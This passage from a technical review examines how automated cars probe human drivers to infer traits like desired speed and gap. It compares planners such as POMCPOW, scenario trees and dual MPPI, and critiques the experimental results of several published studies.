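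Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver would like at that moment. Behind a car with a constant speed, the driver eventually settles at the same speed and a constant gap. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) derive that gap as

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}},$$

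where $s_0$ is the gap the driver keeps in standing traffic and $T$ is the time gap they prefer. With the settings in the simulation, 2 m and 1.5 seconds, the driver settles about 42 m behind. But a driver who wants to do 30 m/s and prefers a time gap of 1.77 seconds settles at the same distance. An observer who sees only the settled state can't tell them apart.

Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, analysed this formula and three others. They found that the intelligent driver model's parameters can't all be worked out from a follower that has settled behind a leader at constant speed. In theory they can be if the leader's speed changes, but quite different drivers can move so similarly that small measurement errors make them hard to tell apart.

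The same problem occurs in real traffic. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (Kesting and Treiber, 2008) fitted the intelligent driver model to recordings of three drivers on a road in Stuttgart. Two of the drivers never had the chance to reach the speed they wanted. Their fitted desired speeds were about 250 km/h, the highest value allowed, but anything from 60 km/h upwards fitted about equally well. Kesting and Treiber concluded that such data provide only a lower bound on the desired speed.

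A blocked driver also wants to go at least this fast, so a sound passive learner would have spread its belief over every speed from 20 m/s upwards. The lack of evidence can explain why the watching car didn't find 25 m/s, but not why it favored 19.86 m/s. The more likely cause is the car's model of the driver, in which driving at about 20 m/s must have counted as evidence of wanting to drive at that speed.

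The run also provided more evidence than the explanation suggests, because the driver did not start out settled. At a gap of 100 m, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.36 m/s² for a driver who wants 25 m/s and a slight deceleration for one who wants 20 m/s. If the automated car holds 20 m/s, the faster driver reaches nearly 22 m/s after about 12 seconds and is still closing the gap after 50 seconds. A passive learner using the right formula could have ruled out 20 m/s as the driver's preferred speed within seconds. The blocked-follower argument is correct for a driver who has already settled, but this run doesn't isolate that case.

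These calculations use the formula for $s^*$ given by Treiber and colleagues, with the speed of the car ahead written as $v_L$ and the driver's comfortable braking as $b$:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,(v - v_L)}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Wang, Lyu and Dolan print a minus sign before the last term, which would make the driver want a smaller gap the faster they closed in on the automated car. Under the first scenario's settings, if the automated car held a constant 20 m/s, the driver would hit it after about half a minute. The published run lasted longer than that with no mention of a collision, so the minus sign is probably a misprint that didn't affect the results.

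### Making room for a merge

In the second scenario, the lane is about to end, and the gaps in the next lane are too small for the human driver. The automated car merges first, then slows down to open a gap for the driver. It has to estimate how large a gap the driver wants. An overestimate makes everyone behind slow down more than necessary, while an underestimate might leave the driver without enough room.

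After 70 seconds, the alternating car's estimate was 48.27 m and the watching car's was 108.62 m. Wang, Lyu and Dolan compare these with 42.18 m, the average for cars at around 20 m/s on a motorway in California. A more direct standard is the simulated driver's desired gap, which its settings put at 2 + 1.5 × 20 = 32 m for a speed of 20 m/s.

| | Gap | Excess over the driver's 32 m |
|---|---|---|
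| Traffic average, with no learning | 42.18 m | 10 m |
| Estimate with probing | 48.27 m | 16 m |
| Gap at the start | 100 m | 68 m |
| Estimate from watching alone | 108.62 m | 77 m |

Probing was far more accurate than watching, but a car that used the traffic average without learning anything would have been more accurate still. The average would do worse with an unusual driver, but only one driver was tested, so we can't tell how often probing would beat the average.

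The watching car's estimate is close to the gap at which the run started. This driver's desired speed is 20 m/s, so the driver has no reason to catch up with a car doing 20 m/s, and the formula gives no finite gap at which the driver would settle. If the automated car held its speed, the driver would drift back from 100 m to about 122 m over the 70 seconds. The average gap would be about 111 m, and 108.62 m is the closest value on the car's list. The car seems to have mistaken the gap it observed for the gap the driver wanted, as it did with speed. The alternating car may have made a smaller error of the same kind, since the same driver would settle 49 m behind a car doing 18 m/s.

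Compared with watching, probing reduced total accelerating and braking by 40% for the automated car, 14% for the human driver and 38% for the other traffic. Most of the benefit presumably came from opening a 48 m gap instead of a 109 m one. If so, using the traffic average would have brought similar reductions without probing.

### What the watching phases are for

Both scenarios compare the alternating car with one that only watches. The results are evidence that probing reveals more than watching, at least when the watching car has a poor model of the driver. Wang, Lyu and Dolan did not test other cycle lengths, continuous probing or a rule for when to stop, so the results do not support five seconds of each over any other division. They also did not test random changes of speed, which might have revealed as much as the planned ones.

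They describe the alternation as a balance between exploitation and exploration, but the car exploits nothing in its watching phases because it doesn't use its estimate until the influence phase. Half of the learning time therefore goes to observations that are usually less informative. The watching phases need another purpose, and there are a few plausible ones, but no one has tested them for this method.

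The most obvious reason to pause between probes is safety. A car that probes by braking shortens the gap behind it, and a pause gives the driver behind time to restore that gap before the next probe. A pause might also preserve some goodwill, since a car that keeps changing speed is unpleasant to follow. Finally, watching could provide a baseline. A driver who slows down after a probe may have been about to slow down anyway, and the car can judge this better if it knows how the driver behaves when left alone.

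Five seconds of watching is probably too short to show how the driver behaves undisturbed. Treiber and colleagues put the time that drivers realistically take to adapt their speed at about 10 seconds in city traffic and 40 seconds on a freeway, so much of the response to a probe would arrive during the next watching phase. The car can still learn from that response.

The planning horizon also fits the schedule poorly. The horizon and the probing phase both last five seconds, so they line up only when the phase begins. Four seconds into the phase, the planner still plans five seconds ahead, although the car will stop probing after one. The objective doesn't account for this, so the planner could start a probe that the schedule cuts short.

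The bandit results showed that a fixed share of probing is wasteful in the long run, but this matters less in an encounter of about a minute. Lyu's later work dropped the fixed alternation. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that rewards low entropy at every step and limits the average cost of the worst predicted outcomes. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu criticise earlier information-seeking controllers for relying on explicit thresholds or probing for too long, and use no separate modes.

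### A test of cycle lengths

A better comparison could borrow from *switchback experiments*, in which researchers repeatedly switch a single unit, such as a city's ride-hailing market, between two treatments. The main difficulty is that the effects of one treatment carry over into the next period. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) shows that the best interval between switches depends on how long these effects last. If the effects last two hours, the experimenter should generally choose the next treatment at random every two hours. Xiong and Chin (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, found that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but increases the variance of the estimate. They used earlier data from a ride-hailing platform to balance these and other errors, and their design had a 33% lower mean squared error than the platform's existing one.

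These experiments measure the effect of a treatment, whereas the car has to learn a trait, so the results apply most directly if the watching phases serve as a baseline. They still help in choosing which schedules to compare. All the probing schedules below would use the same planner and the same 30 values.

| Schedule | Question |
|---|---|
| Watch only, at constant speed | How does the published baseline do? |
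| Watch only, at speeds recorded in real traffic | Do ordinary speed changes reveal enough? |
| Change speed at random | Does it help to plan the probes? |
| Probe continuously | Do the watching phases add anything? |
| Equal phases of 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 seconds | Does the length of the cycle matter? |
| 2 seconds of probing in every 10, or 8 in every 10 | Does the share of probing matter? |
| Phases of random length, averaging 5 seconds | Does regular timing matter? |
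| Probe until the belief stops moving, then watch | Is a stopping rule better than a clock? |

The random phase lengths follow *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), which treats their distribution as a design choice. They would also show whether the five-second cycle coincides with some rhythm in the traffic.

Every schedule should be tested on the same large set of simulated drivers, with varied desired speeds and time gaps and some noise in their behaviour. Half should start settled behind the car and half 100 m back, to separate the blocked-follower problem from the evidence from drivers catching up. A second version of the watching car should use the correct car-following formula, to show how much of the original's error comes from its model. About 900 drivers per schedule would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of drivers the car places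 on the correct side of the 23 m/s cut-off.

Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, estimated all five parameters of the intelligent driver model from a 300-second recording that included cruising, approaching and following. They could not determine the desired speed from recordings without free driving. Simulation runs of 300 seconds would therefore be reasonable, with results also reported at 10, 30 and 50 seconds because few encounters on the road last five minutes.

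The main outcomes would be the probability the car assigns to the true value, the driver's hardest braking, the smallest gap and the time the driver loses. The car will probably learn fastest with continuous probing, because that schedule includes the most probing. A fair test would adjust the safety weight until every probing schedule delays the driver equally, and then compare what the car has learned.

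If continuous probing then did as well as alternation without causing harder braking, the watching phases would have no purpose. If pauses reduced hard braking but their exact length made no difference, the car should resume probing when the gap has recovered rather than after a fixed time. If the estimates improved only with phases of 10 seconds or more, the baseline would be what matters, and in most encounters the car would complete no more than a cycle or two.

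## Simulations: planners that probe only when it helps the task

A car can decide when to probe without a schedule or a reward for information if its planner approximates the Bellman recursion, under which a probe is worthwhile only when it should help the rest of the drive. Several research groups have tested such planners in simulated traffic. They also simulated cars that learn from whatever happens but never plan to learn, and in some traffic these cars do nearly as well.

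### Learning traits without planning to learn them

Computer scientists usually model this kind of problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which an agent chooses actions while part of the state stays hidden. Sunberg and colleagues used one to simulate a car crossing from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. Every other driver had eight hidden traits, including desired speed, desired time gap and politeness, meaning how much weight the driver gives to other people's progress when changing lanes.

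They compared a planner that knew every trait with a baseline that assumed every driver was average. In one set of runs, each driver's traits were independent. When both planners caused an average of 0.5 hard brakings per run, knowing the traits cut the time to reach the left lane by 9 seconds, or 50%. A planner that inferred the traits and treated its best guess as certain did little better than the baseline. Another, which planned using the full probability distribution over the traits, closed about half the gap. In a second set of runs, a single trait, aggressiveness, determined the other eight, and both planners that inferred traits closed the gap completely.

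The difference exists because these drivers spent most of their time near their desired speed, so watching them revealed that speed but little about how they would react to the automated car. If fast drivers are also impolite and follow closely, observing their speed is enough.

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) repeated the experiment with a 1,000-metre limit for the three lane changes. All five planners used the same search method, so they differed mainly in what they learned and what they expected to learn.

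| Planner | Learns from other drivers' behaviour? | What its plans assume |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | No | Every driver is average |
| Random traits | No | Every driver's traits change at random at each step |
| Mean estimate | Yes | The current estimate is exactly right |
| QMDP | Yes | The car will know every trait after one more step |
| POMCPOW | Yes | The belief will change with what the car observes |

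QMDP calculates the reward each action would lead to for each possible trait value, assuming that value is known from the next step onwards, then averages the results over the car's belief. It never gives up reward to gain information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. In the earlier merging example, where each nudge reduces the reward by 0.2, it calculates a value of 2.3 for nudging and 2.5 for waiting, so the car waits. The same calculation makes the car wait at each later step, until the lane ends and it merges behind for a reward of 1. A planner that assumes it can learn the driver's type only from the driver's responses nudges instead, and gets an average reward of 1.44.

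POMCPOW is a planner of this second kind. Before each move it simulates 1,000 possible futures, up to 30 seconds ahead, and keeps a set of weighted guesses about the traits at each point. It typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%, compared with the two planners that learned nothing. (Simulated drivers never crashed, so a run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or went unusually slowly.)

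How much of this came from planning to learn depended on the population of drivers. When one trait determined the rest, the mean estimate, QMDP and POMCPOW all performed close to the level of perfect knowledge, with no significant difference between them, so inference alone was enough. When the traits were independent, QMDP did significantly better than the mean estimate, and POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP, but all three fell well short of perfect knowledge.

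Even with independent traits, POMCPOW may have outperformed QMDP simply by being more careful, so its lead can't be credited to probing alone. QMDP plans as if its uncertainty will vanish, which is wrong and makes it overconfident as well as giving it no reason to gather information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that their car could reach its goal without sacrificing any reward to gather information. A car that has to cross three lanes in a kilometre repeatedly moves in front of other drivers, so it learns from their reactions even if it didn't plan to.

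These are the best results for passive inference in the driving literature covered here, but they assume that drivers' traits are correlated, and the studies don't show how strongly this holds for real drivers. Sunberg and colleagues consider perfect correlation unrealistic, but with a correlation of 0.75 the car could still recover most of the performance it lost by not knowing the traits.

### Probing only where a careful driver would

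In other situations, waiting produces no evidence. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) presents a planner for these situations that also accounts for when a probe would be dangerous.

They based their model of drivers on human driving. Ten participants each drove in a simulator alongside a car controlled by an experimenter, eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively. The researchers used these 160 encounters to train the model to predict each type of driver's acceleration from the cars' positions and speeds and both drivers' last few actions. Predictions were poor without the recent actions, but two steps of history were enough.

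Their planner does use a bonus for exploration, unlike the others in this section, but it scales the bonus by what a careful driver would do. The bonus for taking action $c$ in situation $x$ is

$$\beta\; p(x,c)\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_{\text{new}} - b \rVert_1,$$

where the last factor is the expected change in the belief and $p(x,c)$ reflects how often the experimenter, who had instructions to drive carefully, took that action in that situation. It is about 0.01 for an action the experimenter never took, 0.50 after five demonstrations and 0.90 after 45. The planner therefore treats an unfamiliar probe as a dangerous one.

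Chen, Hsu and Lee tested the planner in a lane change, an intersection and a merge, with 200 runs of each. In the first version of each scenario, the automated car started slowly or at a safe distance. With the exploration bonus, the car reached its goal significantly sooner than with the same planner without the bonus. The planner with the bonus also did better than a simple rule of exploring for a fixed number of steps and then going ahead only if the other driver slowed. Near-misses, in which the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds, occurred in under 2% of runs with every planner.

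In the second version, the automated car started close to the other driver and at high speed. Without the demonstrations, the planner still probed. It got through faster but caused many near-misses, and its near-miss rate at the intersection exceeded the 35% that a 1972 study had estimated for everyday traffic. With the demonstrations, the car held back, learned the driver's type more slowly and had significantly fewer near-misses in all three scenarios. The simple rule also caused many near-misses because its two exploratory steps were already too dangerous.

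The demonstrations only shrink the bonus, so they won't stop a dangerous move that the driving goal favors. They also conflict with the paper's theoretical guarantee. Chen, Hsu and Lee prove that their car comes close to the best possible plan if $\beta$ is large enough, but the required $\beta$ grows as the smallest value of $p$ falls. The required $\beta$ is so large that even the least demonstrated action gets at least as big a bonus as it would without demonstrations, which defeats their purpose. The car in the experiments used a $\beta$ chosen by trial, so the safety results don't depend on the guarantee.

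### A tree of possible replies

Hu and Fisac leave out the bonus. Their planner builds a *scenario tree* that starts from the cars' current positions and the current belief. It samples a few possible values of the other driver's traits, along with some random disturbance, and predicts the driver's response for each. Each response creates a new branch with its own positions and updated belief, and the tree can branch again from there. The planner then chooses an action for every point in the tree to minimise the expected cost, weighting each branch by its probability.

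In earlier scenario trees for driving, the designer or the current belief fixed the branches in advance. Here the replies, the updated beliefs and the probabilities all depend on the car's own actions. Suppose there is a single trait with variance $P$, and the driver's reply shifts by $h(c)$ for each unit of the trait when the car takes action $c$. If the noise in the reply has variance $\sigma^2$, the new variance satisfies

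$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{h(c)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $P = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, one observation lowers the variance only to 4.2 in a position where the trait hardly affects the driver's reply ($h = 0.2$), but to 0.8 in a position where it matters a lot ($h = 1$). The planner can calculate that a slightly different path would reduce the variance more, and it takes that path only if the added information lowers the expected cost of the drive.

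The tree grows exponentially, so Hu and Fisac let it branch only for the first few steps. During these *dual-control steps*, the plan includes what the car will learn from each reply. During the *exploitation steps* that follow, each branch continues without splitting, and the car acts on what it has learned by then. Their illustration has two dual-control steps and four exploitation steps. With four branches at each split, this gives 16 scenarios instead of the 4,096 that would result from branching at all six steps.

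Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so in that illustration the car plans to learn only from replies within the next 0.4 seconds. A simulated driver can reply that fast, but a person usually takes longer. Hu and Fisac prove that the car's actions can affect its later uncertainty, but they don't prove that it probes the right amount. According to the later journal version of the paper, the planner's approximations generally prevent it from finding the best balance.

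### Crashing, or staying stuck

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others. One added a reward for information, in the style of Sadigh and colleagues, with a carefully tuned weight. The other three did not probe. The first used a similar tree but did not update the belief inside it, the second acted as if its current estimate were right, and the third identified the pattern of behaviour the other driver seemed to follow and adapted to it. All five updated their beliefs in the same way as they drove, so this comparison separates the effect of planning from that of inference better than the comparison between QMDP and POMCPOW does.

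The main test was overtaking a driver who might be focused or distracted and might prefer either lane. Only a focused driver makes room. Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials of each planner at each of several caution settings. Their own planner achieved the best combinations of a low score and few collisions, where the score combines deviation from the intended path with control effort. The planner with the reward for information could also keep collisions low, but always with a higher score. Hu and Fisac report only that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15% at its least cautious settings, and 15% is far too high for a road. Their planner penalized collisions heavily but did not forbid them.

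In one trial, the car started out wrongly certain that the other driver preferred the left lane. The car using the scenario-tree planner approached along the middle of the road, which revealed the driver's real preference and left room to escape. When the driver later changed lanes, the car swerved right and avoided a crash. The car using the planner with a reward for information also learned the preference early, but missed the more efficient route past the driver on the right. With each of the three planners that did not probe, the car crashed.

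In another trial, the driver was willing to make room. The tree planner found this out and overtook in 6 seconds. The planner that adapted to the driver's apparent behaviour was still stuck behind after 10 seconds, because it never did anything that would have revealed this. In the two trials, not knowing how the driver would respond led to opposite problems. Hu and Fisac report how often each planner crashed, but not how often it failed to overtake.

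Planning to learn also takes computing time. The table gives the average time a desktop computer took to plan one step, where each step lasted 0.2 seconds.

| Planner | One other person | Three other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Fisac's tree | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
| Tree with a reward for information | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Tree without belief updates | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
| Current estimate treated as right | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
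| Fitting in with apparent behaviour | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

Only one of the five planners kept up with a single driver, and it didn't probe. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes using the computationally heavy planner only when the car needs to probe. In one simulated ramp merge, the car accelerated briefly, the other driver yielded, and the car switched to a lighter planner once its belief about the driver had settled. The heavy planner ran 8.6% of the time.

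### A separate safety filter

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) added a filter that checks each action before the car takes it. The filter substitutes a backup manoeuvre if any possible response from the other driver could then put the car where it might be unable to avoid a collision. This guarantees safety as long as the car starts in a safe position and the designer knows the limits on what other people and outside disturbances can do. Because emergency manoeuvres are inefficient, the planner also predicts where in the tree the filter would override an action, and tries to avoid those situations.

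With the filter, the planner had no collisions in 50 overtaking trials or in 50 trials with a pedestrian at an intersection. Its cost was 19% lower in the overtaking trials and 25% lower in the pedestrian trials than that of the best unfiltered version with settings cautious enough to avoid collisions. The filter lets the planner probe freely until it gets close to danger, instead of having to be cautious everywhere.

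In a demonstration with one-tenth-scale cars, the automated car overtook smoothly only when it both probed the other car and anticipated the filter. The other car was programmed to make way once the automated car came close enough. With a filter but no probing, the automated car was too cautious and never overtook. When it probed without anticipating the filter, it overtook aggressively and triggered emergency manoeuvres.

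Hu and colleagues then replaced the simulated driver with 50 recordings of real drivers from Waymo's data, and gave every planner the filter. The tree planner had an average cost of 1.35, compared with 1.57 for the planner with a reward for information and 1.81 to 1.89 for the planners that did not probe. Anticipating the filter lowered the cost to 1.09. The difference between the tree planner and the planner with a reward for information was clear with simulated drivers, but was not statistically significant with the recorded ones ($p = 0.123$).

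A recorded driver moves the same way whatever the car does. Probing can therefore show that this driver isn't reacting, which is useful to know, but it can never show that a driver is willing to make room. Although the recordings capture how people really drive, the test doesn't realistically represent how they respond to the car, which is what a probe is meant to reveal.

### Merging where there is no gap

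*Active Learning with Dual Model Predictive Path-Integral Control* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2023) tested a merge where passive observation should do badly. Five cars drove along a main road at 10 m/s, 8 metres apart, and an automated car had to merge between two of them before its lane ended. One driver, chosen at random, would make room if the automated car tried to move in ahead, but the other four never would. As long as the automated car kept pace with the traffic, no gap opened and it couldn't tell which driver would make room.

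Knaup and colleagues' planner draws 3,000 random sequences of control commands instead of building a tree. It predicts how the traffic would respond to each sequence and how its own belief would change, then averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with lower predicted costs. They compared it with two planners that used the same method but didn't predict how their beliefs would change. One acted on the average trait values, and the other on the whole current belief. The more detailed simulation had a shorter lane and up to two friendly drivers.

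| | Average traits | Whole belief | Planning to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful merges, simple simulation | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Successful merges, detailed simulation | 37% | 31% | 67% |
| Average peak acceleration | 1.89 m/s² | 1.21 m/s² | 2.55 m/s² |

No planner caused a collision, and the one that planned to learn kept slightly more distance from other cars on average. In a typical run, all three started the same way, but when the nearest driver didn't yield, the one that planned to learn braked sharply and tested whether the driver behind would, while the others held their speed and waited for a gap. The harder acceleration and braking came from these probes. Unlike Hu and Fisac's planner, this planner ran in real time, producing about ten plans a second on a single graphics card.

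Some of the advantage may come from optimism. When the planner simulates a future observation, it averages the driver's predicted replies and updates its belief as if it had seen the average, rather than considering separately that the driver might yield or refuse. Suppose the car assigns probability 0.8 to a driver being friendly, a friendly driver would slow by 1 m/s, an aggressive one wouldn't slow, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The average reply is to slow by 0.8 m/s, which is closer to a friendly driver's reply, so the predicted belief rises to 0.93. A correct calculation would update on each possible reply separately, and the expected belief would stay at 0.8, because the possible increases and decreases cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

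Knaup and colleagues gave the car a starting belief of 0.8 that each driver was friendly, although only one in five was in the simple simulation. All three planners started with this belief, but only one inflated it further while planning. This could explain why that planner so readily left a driver who had refused and tried the next one. Moving on like this helps in this task, but it might not on a road where a wrong guess was more dangerous. Testing a version that considered each reply separately would show how much of the gain comes from planning to learn.

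*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) repeated the comparison with some human involvement. A person controlled the following distance of a "friendly" vehicle and increased it only when the automated car tried to merge in front. Both planners that accounted for future learning merged within 15 metres in every trial. The planner that didn't had to wait until it happened to be next to the friendly vehicle and a gap opened. Because the person was following the experimenters' rule, the trials tested how the automated car handled a vehicle under human control, but not how it handled a person's own choices.

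Probing helps more in packed merging than in freeway driving because a merging car gets less evidence without it. On the freeway, a car that keeps changing lanes sees many reactions as it drives, and passive inference can capture most of the benefit if people's traits are correlated. A car beside a line of traffic with no gaps sees almost no reactions until it provokes one.

### Drivers who behave as the planner expects

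Most of these planners were tested with simulated drivers that followed the planners' own models or something close to them, an advantage the planners would not have on a road.

| Study | How the simulated drivers behaved | How the planner predicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Sunberg and Kochenderfer | Standard formulas for following and changing lanes | The same formulas |
| Chen, Hsu and Lee | A model learned from ten people | The same model, simplified into a table |
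| Hu and Fisac | A game between the two drivers | A game solved by the same method |
| Hu and colleagues | A different model, then recordings | A game, as before |
| Knaup and colleagues | A formula for traffic near a merge | The same formula, with too hopeful a starting belief |

A matching model probably helps probing more than watching. To learn by watching, a car needs to know how different people drive in ordinary traffic, which designers can check against recordings. Probing also requires knowing how people would respond to an unusual move, and recordings contain few examples of that. In a matched simulation the car interprets every response correctly, but it could misread the responses of real people, as in the earlier example of the driver looking at a phone.

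Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested some kinds of mismatch between the drivers a planner expected and those it met. Assuming the wrong correlation between traits did little harm, but underestimating how much drivers varied was a bigger problem. When desired time gaps actually ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of 1 to 2, and the other traits widened in proportion, every planner did significantly worse, even relative to one with perfect knowledge. Overestimating the variation did almost no harm, so a car should start with a broad belief. But all the drivers in these tests followed the same formulas and differed only in their parameters.

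Hu and colleagues also built simulated drivers whose behaviour lay outside the planner's hypotheses. Planning to learn still gave significantly lower costs than a similar tree without it, both when overtaking and at the intersection ($p < 0.001$). This is the strongest evidence in the group that planning to learn can help even when the planner's model is wrong, although the same team designed both the drivers and the planner.

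## Simulations: probing that fades as uncertainty falls

A planner with a reward for information gains less from probing as it learns, because it has less uncertainty left to reduce. Three controllers from 2025 and 2026 use this effect. A fourth has no separate reward for information and instead predicts how other drivers would react to each of its candidate plans. All four can hold back a probe that looks dangerous. They did well in simulation, but some of their leads over rival planners are smaller than the sampling error.

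### Several predicted futures

Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, started with a predictor that gives three possible paths for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each. The predictor ignores how the other driver might react to the car, so they reweighted its probabilities with the Boltzmann model. If the predictor gives path $k$ a probability of $p_k$, and $U_\phi(k,c)$ is the driver's utility for that path when the car follows plan $c$, the new probability is

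$$\hat p_k(c) = \frac{p_k\, e^{U_\phi(k,c)}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{U_\phi(j,c)}}.$$

The hidden trait $\phi$ is a set of weights on speed, distance from other vehicles and lane position. For each path the driver might take, the planner calculates the belief the car would then hold. It compares the old belief with each new one using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The reward is the average of these divergences, with every path weighted equally. In the earlier example with courteous and pushy drivers, the reward for a nudge would be 0.22 nats when both types are equally likely, but only 0.06 after the driver has yielded twice.

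To keep probes safe, the planner drops the reward for any path whose risk exceeds a threshold. The risk of path $k$ is $p_k(1+e^{-\alpha W})$, where $W$ measures the distance between the car's intended position and the other vehicle's predicted one. This risk cannot exceed 2, but the published threshold is 5, so the cutoff never takes effect. A separate penalty for getting close to other vehicles, with nine times the weight of the information reward, presumably restrained the car instead.

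In 200 simulated lane changes, the car got fully into the target lane in 98% of runs. The same planner managed 82% without probing, and an existing planner that only limits the estimated probability of a collision managed 62%. The 16-point gain from probing is more than five times its standard error. (The paper describes the version without probing as having zero weight on safety, but this is probably a misprint for the weight on information.)

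At an intersection with seven other vehicles, the success rates were 96%, 93% and 89%. If these also come from 200 runs each, the 3-point gain from probing has a standard error of 2.3 points, so chance could explain it. In the lane changes, the simulated drivers' preferences covered the same three things as the planner's model of them. At the intersection, a controller trained by reinforcement learning drove the other vehicles, so the planner's model was wrong. We would expect probing to help less here if it relies on a good model, although the intersection also left less room for improvement.

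Gadginmath and colleagues also tested a driver who switched from defensive to aggressive. When the switch came after 7 seconds, the car's estimate took 0.7 seconds to reflect it, and the car completed its merge. When the switch came after 2 seconds, the car got only partly into the target lane. Information from a probe can therefore become outdated before the car finishes acting on it.

### A limit on the worst cases

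The planner of Chakravarty and colleagues has a belief with two levels. The first covers the driver's intent, which can be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The second covers how the driver would carry out each intent, such as yielding by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of intent $i$, and $w_{i,k}$ is the probability that a driver with that intent would carry it out in manner $k$, the planner rewards actions that should lower

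$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i \;-\; \sum_i \sum_k w_{i,k} \ln w_{i,k}.$$

The second sum gives every intent the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose there are three manners for each intent and the car knows exactly what the driver is doing. $H$ could still be 2.2 nats, half its maximum, because of uncertainty about how the driver would have carried out the other two intents. The reward could therefore encourage probing that is no longer useful. Multiplying each intent's part of the second sum by $\pi_i$ would fix this.

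The planner limits dangerous probes with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average outcome across a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For each combination of intent and manner, it simulates 100 futures and requires the average cost of the worst five to stay below a limit. It then uses *covariance steering* to find an action that brings the car's own predicted motion, including the uncertainty in that prediction, close to a target for that combination.

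Finally, the car applies the average of these actions, weighted by probability. The CVaR limit applies to each action but not to the average. If it is best to speed up and merge ahead of a cooperative driver, but to brake and merge behind an aggressive one, the average might leave the car alongside the other driver.

Chakravarty and colleagues ran four planners 500 times in each of two scenarios.

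| Planner | Merging: success | Merging: time | Intersection: success | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |
| Gadginmath and colleagues | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
| Limit on collision probability, no probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
| Wang, Lyu and Dolan (five seconds of watching, five of probing) | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |

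The new planner's leads of 4 and 6 points have standard errors of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The alternating method came last in both scenarios, behind a planner that never probes. Lyu and Dolan helped develop both the alternating method and the new one, so they had no obvious reason to put the older method at a disadvantage. But they had designed the older method to spend most of a minute learning about a driver and then influence where that driver goes, not to merge quickly.

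The results for the middle two planners depend heavily on who ran the test. In the lane changes that Gadginmath and colleagues simulated, their planner beat the one with a collision limit by 36 points and was 2.4 seconds faster. In this test, their planner led by only 5 points and was half a second slower.

The simulated drivers reacted to probes in a fixed, predictable way, which makes probes easy to interpret. Even so, the new planner sometimes failed in dense, very fast traffic, where it was hard to make a meaningful probe. As a result, the car misjudged some aggressive drivers and committed to unsafe paths, which led to crashes or unfinished manoeuvres. Part of the problem may be that the information reward covers only the next step, a tenth of a second, which is too short for a person to respond. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest planning probes over several steps.

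### Learned predictions that respond to the plan

The planners described so far rely on a fairly simple model of what drivers want. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a type of neural network that learns from large collections of recorded traffic. The network predicts everyone's movements one step at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The planner draws many random plans for the car, groups similar ones, and has the network generate several possible reactions to each group. It then scores each plan on progress, speed and the probability of a collision, with an extra penalty if that probability exceeds a threshold.

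The planner gets no reward for information, but Mustafa and colleagues argue that it still has a reason to probe, because a plan that leaves another driver's reaction unclear spreads the predictions over more of the road and raises the estimated risk. This is a reason to prefer predictable outcomes, which is slightly different from valuing information. Each candidate plan is a fixed sequence of commands, so it can't include merging if the driver yields and dropping back otherwise. The car can respond to what it learns only when it replans.

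When merging into an adjacent lane, the car succeeded in 75% of runs. A planner whose predictions ignored the car's plan succeeded in 37.5%, and a version that predicted reactions to the plan but kept the probabilities of the predicted futures fixed over the planning horizon succeeded in 56.25%. The paper reports 20 runs, but these percentages fit 16 runs, with 12, 6 and 9 successes. If there were 16 runs, two equally good planners would differ by at least as much as the best and worst did here about 7% of the time.

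At an on-ramp, the new planner had no collisions in 20 runs, while its four rivals had two to five each. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 14%. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the new planner had no collisions and got stuck once in 20 runs, while the version with fixed probabilities collided twice and got stuck six times.

These tests avoid one weakness of many earlier simulations, because the simulated drivers followed a formula that the planner did not use. But learning from recordings creates a different problem, because people usually start to merge when the other driver already seems willing to make room. A network trained on such recordings could wrongly learn that the merge caused the other driver to yield, and then predict too much yielding in response to a probe.

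### One number for probing and safety

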